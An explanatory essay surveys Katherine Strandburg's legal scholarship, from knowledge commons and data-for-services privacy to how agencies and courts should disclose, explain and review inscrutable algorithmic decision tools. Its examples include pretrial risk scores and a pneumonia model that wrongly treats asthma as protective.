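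So far the method has been more useful for correcting oversimplified accounts of particular groups. In Galaxy Zoo, for example, thousands of volunteers classify galaxies from telescope images. Madison found that the project began with an Oxford doctoral student who had more galaxies than he could classify, and that professional scientists continued to lead it, although it became a celebrated example of amateurs organizing themselves online.

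The first book, *Governing Knowledge Commons* (Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg, 2014), contained 11 case studies, ranging from astronomy to early aircraft design. After the medical volume, the Cambridge University Press series covered privacy and markets in 2021, smart cities in 2023 and misinformation in 2025. Strandburg co-edited the privacy volume and is still one of the three series editors. *The environmental knowledge commons* (Raymond, Shackelford and colleagues, March 2026) extended the approach to subjects such as corporate environmental reporting and tracking objects in space. Its list of earlier volumes does not include *Governing Corporate Knowledge Commons*, on shared knowledge within and between organizations, so the corporate volume is probably the most recent.

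### Paying with data

Online companies also pool information from large numbers of people, who have little say in the rules. In "Free Fall: The Online Market's Consumer Preference Disconnect" (2013), Strandburg argued that handing over data does not serve the same function as paying a price. She was rejecting a common defense of these companies, that users agree to pay for free services with their data.

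Suppose a map app costs $3 a month. People will buy it only if it is worth that much to them, and if too many leave, the company learns that it has to improve the app or charge less. Now suppose the app is free but records everywhere its users go. A customer cannot judge whether it is worth using because she has no way to find out how much the recording will harm her. It may do her no harm, or an insurer may buy the records in five years and raise her premiums. The harm may also depend on what other data the insurer has, so she cannot tell how much of it to blame on the app. When she uses the app anyway, the company learns that she likes the maps, but not whether she accepts the tracking.

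The company's revenue comes from advertisers, so it has a strong incentive to learn what they want. If it doubles the data it collects, advertisers may pay more, while users who have not noticed the change stay. When a customer pays a $3 price, the company gains what the customer loses, but with data the gain and the loss may be unrelated. A record of a woman's location might be worth a fraction of a cent to an advertiser and put her in danger if she is hiding from a stalker.

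Advertising alone does not cause this problem. Television viewers also watch programs for free, but they can see how long the commercials last and change the channel if there are too many. Longer privacy policies would not solve the problem, because a company often cannot predict what someone will do with the data years later.

Offering a paid version seems more promising, since users can consider an actual price. In 2023 Meta began letting Europeans choose between personalized ads and a monthly subscription, initially €9.99 on the web. Users who see that fee know what Meta charges to stop showing them ads, but not how much the tracking might harm them, so those who decline to pay may still be making the uninformed choice that Strandburg described.

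At the Privacy Research Group in October 2026, Patrick Lin discussed surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge customers different amounts for the same product. He argued that without a public price, customers have trouble comparing offers or knowing whether a company is treating them unfairly. He concluded that laws against the practice will fall short unless they also address the data collection that makes it possible.

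## Automated decision tools, from 2017 to 2026

In April 2017 the Information Law Institute held a two-day conference on when people who use algorithms to make decisions should have to explain them. According to NYU Law's *Algorithms and Explanations* (2017), Strandburg spoke on the opening panel, which was about the case for giving reasons in law and ethics. The institute had held conferences on algorithms in 2013 and 2015, but her main writing on the subject came after the 2017 conference. Two of the moderators, John Nay and Ignacio Cofone, later became her co-authors. Her reasons for taking up the subject do not appear in these works, so the link between the conference and her later writing is inferred from names and dates.

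In *Generalizability* (2019), Nay and Strandburg observed that scholars had given much attention to whether decision tools were fair and transparent, but little to how well they handled new cases. A tool generalizes well if it is as accurate on new cases as on the data its developers built it from. For example, a lender might train a model on loans from a decade when house prices rose every year. The model may predict defaults well until prices fall, because its data include no loans from a period of falling prices. No calculation can fully measure this weakness in advance, since it depends on cases nobody has seen yet.

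They connected the problem to the old legal choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules are predictable but can give bad results in situations their drafters did not foresee. Standards let an official respond to the situation, but they make decisions somewhat less consistent. Software applies the same calculation to every case, which makes it an extreme kind of rule, so somebody has to decide when a person may override it.

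### Who owes explanations to whom

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) argued that algorithms need to be explained to the people who design and run decision systems as well as to those the decisions affect, such as someone refused a loan. Most of the debate had been about the people affected. Systems that handle many cases usually divide the work among three groups. Agenda setters choose the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to each case. Strandburg borrowed the last two terms from administrative law but also used them for private bodies. At a bank, the directors might set the agenda, the credit department write the lending criteria and the loan officers adjudicate. In a democratic government, the ultimate agenda setter is the public, often acting through legislatures and courts.

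Each group depends on explanations from the others. Agenda setters need to know what the criteria are and why the rulemakers chose them to judge whether the criteria serve the goals. Adjudicators need to understand the criteria well enough to apply them to unusual cases, and they owe reasons to the person affected and to anyone who reviews the decision. Specialists within the rulemaking body also have to explain their work to one another. A tool is inscrutable if people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to a prediction, even with full access to it, and such a tool can hinder all these explanations.

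Strandburg answered the common objection that human minds are black boxes too by arguing that the law requires reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. The requirement does not depend on officials reporting their thoughts accurately, and a large agency has no single mind to report on. Having to write reasons down can expose gaps in them, and it discourages officials from deciding on grounds they could not defend. Reasons also let other people check a decision without knowing what the official was thinking. If an agency refuses a benefit because the applicant earns more than $2,000 a month, she can produce her pay slips, and the next applicant can insist on the same limit.

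Her model for these duties was the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make regulations. Under its "notice and comment" process, an agency publishes a proposed rule with its data and reasoning, and the public can respond. The agency has to consider the comments and answer the major criticisms when it publishes the final rule. If someone then sues, the court takes a "hard look" at the agency's record. The judges check whether the agency considered the important factors, had evidence and reasoned consistently, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. They can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

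Inscrutable models fit badly into this process because an agency cannot publish one in a form that lets readers work out how a given case would be decided. One response would be to exclude such models from regulations. Strandburg thought this was right for some decisions, but that as a general policy it would give up useful tools and tempt agencies and courts to interpret the duty to explain more narrowly. She considered it worse to pretend that the tools are not rules, and suspected that this was closer to what agencies were doing.

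*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert 2026) describes how something similar still happens. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from the software it uses to assess detainees, and did so without formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this halved releases. Anyone who heard about the change could have understood it, so the obstacle was a lack of notice rather than an inscrutable model.

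Strandburg proposed a middle course, which begins by separating what people can explain about a tool from what they cannot. She identified four parts that are as easy to explain as an ordinary rule. A tool that helps judges decide whom to release before trial might have these:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision criterion | What the tool is supposed to assess | The danger that the defendant will commit a serious crime |
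| Outcome variable | What the tool actually predicts | Any arrest before trial |
| Features | The facts it uses | Age, past arrests, missed court dates |
| Combination scheme | How the judge should use the result | Weigh the score with the evidence at the hearing |

The rulemaker would have to publish all four as part of the rule and could not leave any out on grounds of trade secrecy. It would also have to keep a record for later review, including a summary of the training data, the data's sources, and the methods and results of the tests. The data themselves would normally stay confidential to protect privacy, and some technical details might too.

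### Predicting the wrong thing

The pretrial tool in the table predicts arrests of any kind, but the judge cares about serious crime, a flaw that Strandburg used as an example. Suppose judges release 1,000 defendants in each of two neighborhoods, and police later arrest 20 people from each group for serious crimes. One neighborhood has many more patrols, so police also arrest 280 of its defendants for minor offenses such as drinking in public, compared with 80 in the other. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly will give the two groups average risks of 30 percent and 10 percent. A judge who reads these scores as a measure of danger will detain far more people from the first neighborhood, although the rate of serious arrests is 2 percent in both.

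Testing the tool against arrest records would not reveal the mistake, because the tool predicts arrests correctly. Publishing the outcome variable would reveal it, even to readers who know nothing about how the model works. But correcting the mistake leaves less data. Only 40 of the 400 arrests in this example are for serious crimes, so a tool that predicts the right outcome has a tenth as many cases to learn from. Strandburg thought this kind of trade-off between a better measure and more data was common, because developers often rely on data collected for another purpose.

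She also worried that agencies would leave such choices to their contractors. Choosing the outcome variable is a decision about whom to jail, though it may look like a technical job for the IT department. Many agencies buy their tools ready-made, under confidentiality agreements that can keep the details even from the agency. She recommended that large agencies hire at least one data scientist and that small ones share the expense.

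Someone also has to read what the agency publishes. Well-funded groups have often dominated notice and comment. Strandburg cited a study of three federal rulemakings in which individuals sent between 72 and 99 percent of the comments, but nearly all of those were form letters in two of the three. She therefore relied mainly on advocacy groups, which can build expertise and hire data scientists. Relying on them seems realistic for pretrial release, where such groups already exist, but less so for the hundreds of small tools that cities and counties buy.

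### When nobody can read the rule

Publishing the four parts would not have been enough in a case involving pneumonia patients. Researchers had trained a neural network to predict which patients were at high risk, and it did very well in tests. They also used the same data to build a less accurate model that people could read. When they read it, they found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana, who worked on the study, spoke at the 2017 conference.

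The pattern arose because hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did well. Suppose 20 percent of these patients would die with ordinary care but only 5 percent die in intensive care, while 10 percent of other patients die. The records would then mislead a model by showing asthma patients dying half as often as everyone else. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would take away the care that was keeping asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not help, because those records contain the same pattern.

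Nothing in the published description would look wrong either. Death is a sensible outcome to predict, asthma is a sensible feature to include, and the test results were excellent. The doctors and data scientists could have foreseen the problem, but they noticed it only when they read the simpler model. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. Because it fit the data more closely, it might also have learned other dangerous patterns absent from the simpler model, and the researchers had no way to check. Strandburg concluded that the disclosure duties she proposed preserve most of what explanation does for accountability but only part of what it does for generalizability. In her view, the agenda setters, including the public where appropriate, should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

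She acknowledged that approximate explanations can help. In another study, a model that distinguished wolves from dogs did well on its training photos but failed on a larger set. Almost every wolf in the training photos stood in snow. After researchers showed people which parts of the pictures had mattered, nearly everyone realized that the model was relying on the snow.

Interpretability research has advanced since then, which weakens her premise somewhat. Researchers can now identify many of the concepts inside a neural network and trace some of the steps that lead to an output, so they have a better chance of finding something like the asthma pattern. But as *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) explains in summarizing the debate, an explanation that matched an inscrutable model completely would be as hard to read as the model. A simplified explanation can still reveal a great deal, but it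 may leave out the error that matters. For high-stakes decisions, it therefore still makes sense to ask whether a readable model would be accurate enough.

### Testing tools against people

Agencies can also find such errors by continuing to compare the tool's decisions with human ones. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, proposed that agencies have officials decide a random set of cases without the tool. In the pneumonia example, doctors working without the model would send asthma patients to intensive care while the model rated them low risk. A reviewer would notice the conflict without understanding the model. Agencies could use the same method on a contractor's secret software, and their staff would keep the skills needed to decide cases themselves. The main drawback is that people whose cases are decided without the tool lose any benefit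 it offers.

This works better than disclosure for errors that nobody thought to look for, but it works poorly for rare ones. If a hospital reserves 500 of its 10,000 patients, a condition that affects one patient in 500 will appear about once among them. The comparison also depends on measuring the right thing. If reviewers count any arrest as a failure, the pretrial tool may appear to outperform judges who sensibly ignored the risk of minor offenses. Strandburg's first duty would expose that mistake. The two proposals therefore work better together than alone, even though Engstrom and Ho presented theirs as a way to avoid the uncertainty of rulemaking. They also thought that notice and comment suits tools for awarding benefits better than tools for choosing whom to investigate, since disclosure could make the latter less effective, which is a reasonable limit on the duty to publish.

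*Machine Rulemaking*, an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, raises a different objection. It places Strandburg in a middle group of scholars, who think that agencies can often satisfy existing law when they use machine learning but that the law may need to change. In one hypothetical case, the Food and Drug Administration has a model that predicts serious harm to children from drugs with a certain combination of features. The agency does not know why the combination would be dangerous, but it imposes extra requirements on those drugs because the model has done well in tests. The agency could probably survive hard look review by showing that it built and tested the model carefully, but that would not show that this particular prediction made sense. Likewise, if a statute requires the agency to consider three factors, it can supply the model with data on all three and still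 not know whether the model gives one of them almost no weight.

The note proposes that, after a rule takes effect, agencies publish yearly reports on error rates and strange results, and that people be able to challenge the decision to keep using a model. The proposal rests partly on the claim that models keep learning while in use, which is not true of many of them. But even a model that never changes can become less accurate as the world changes, so there is still good reason to require later reports. They would be a natural addition to Strandburg's record, which mainly covers the time before adoption. They would be hard to get, however, because by the note's own account Congress is unlikely to act and courts rarely overturn an agency's refusal to reconsider a rule.

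Cox questions whether a demand for explanations favors human decision makers at all. Her argument concerns judges who are unsure what they ought to do. For example, a judge may think it slightly more likely than not that the law permits an eviction, but also think that allowing it would be a grave injustice if she is wrong. She may reasonably rule for the tenant to avoid the worse mistake. Her opinion will then probably set out the legal case for the tenant and leave out her doubts, so it will not match the reasoning that decided the case. If even a conscientious judge does not provide a fully accurate explanation, we cannot reject machines merely because they don't provide one.

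Strandburg never asked for explanations to reveal how a decision came about, so this objection, though strong against anyone who does, does not apply to her. Her argument does raise a related problem: if reasons need not match the thought behind them, an agency might offer a plausible justification for a model's outputs as an explanation. But officials will apply the text of an ordinary rule, so people can use it to predict and challenge later decisions. They could not use the agency's justification this way, because the model's scores would not depend on it.

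Strandburg's essay said that courts generally had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). If a statute requires an "individual determination" and an agency claims that a score is enough, judges now decide for themselves what the phrase means. Courts still apply hard look review to an agency's facts and policy choices, so the record she proposed would still be useful.

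### Adjudicators, simulations and synthetic data

The 2019 essay is mostly about the people who write the criteria, while *Adjudicating with Inscrutable Decision Rules* (Strandburg, 2021) turns to those who have to apply them. The 2019 essay had already illustrated the difficulty they face. An official can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing the reasons for it, but federal judges may depart from the sentencing guidelines, and they cannot do this sensibly without knowing what a recommended sentence is based on.

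A judge who receives a score from an inscrutable tool lacks information she needs to weigh it. For example, a defendant with a high risk score may have just started treatment for addiction. If the tool has already counted the treatment, lowering the risk further would count it twice. If it has not, ignoring the treatment would be unfair. The judge can learn from a published list of features whether the tool considered treatment, but not how much it changed this defendant's score. Telling judges to use their discretion therefore does not solve the problem.

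In 2021 Strandburg also returned to simulation, her main method as a physicist. The Engelberg Center lists two papers from that year on agent-based models, in which many simple actors follow rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern. She and Sebastian Benthall published "Agent-Based Modeling as a Legal Theory Tool" in a physics journal. "At the Boundary of Law and Software" was about using such models to design regulations. Her co-authors on that paper were Benthall, Michael Tschantz, Erez Hatna and Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of the method.

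A classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why the method could be useful in law. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot without any encouragement, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter instead needs two, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical on average, so a model of the average person would miss the difference. A law that slightly changes how people respond to one another could likewise have a huge effect or none. The method's weakness is that researchers have to choose the rules the actors follow. Physicists often know how particles interact, but nobody knows people's thresholds for joining in nearly as well, and small errors in them can reverse the result.

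More recently, Strandburg wrote "Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law" with Cofone and Nicholas Tilmes. Synthetic data are artificial records that developers use instead of or alongside records about real people. The kind of synthetic data matters legally because the risks differ. Artificial patients that closely copy real ones may reveal private information, while simulated patients may reveal nothing about anyone but may be inaccurate if the simulation's assumptions are wrong. Synthetic records can also repeat flaws in the originals. For example, artificial patients modeled on the pneumonia records would still make asthma look protective, no matter how many were generated.
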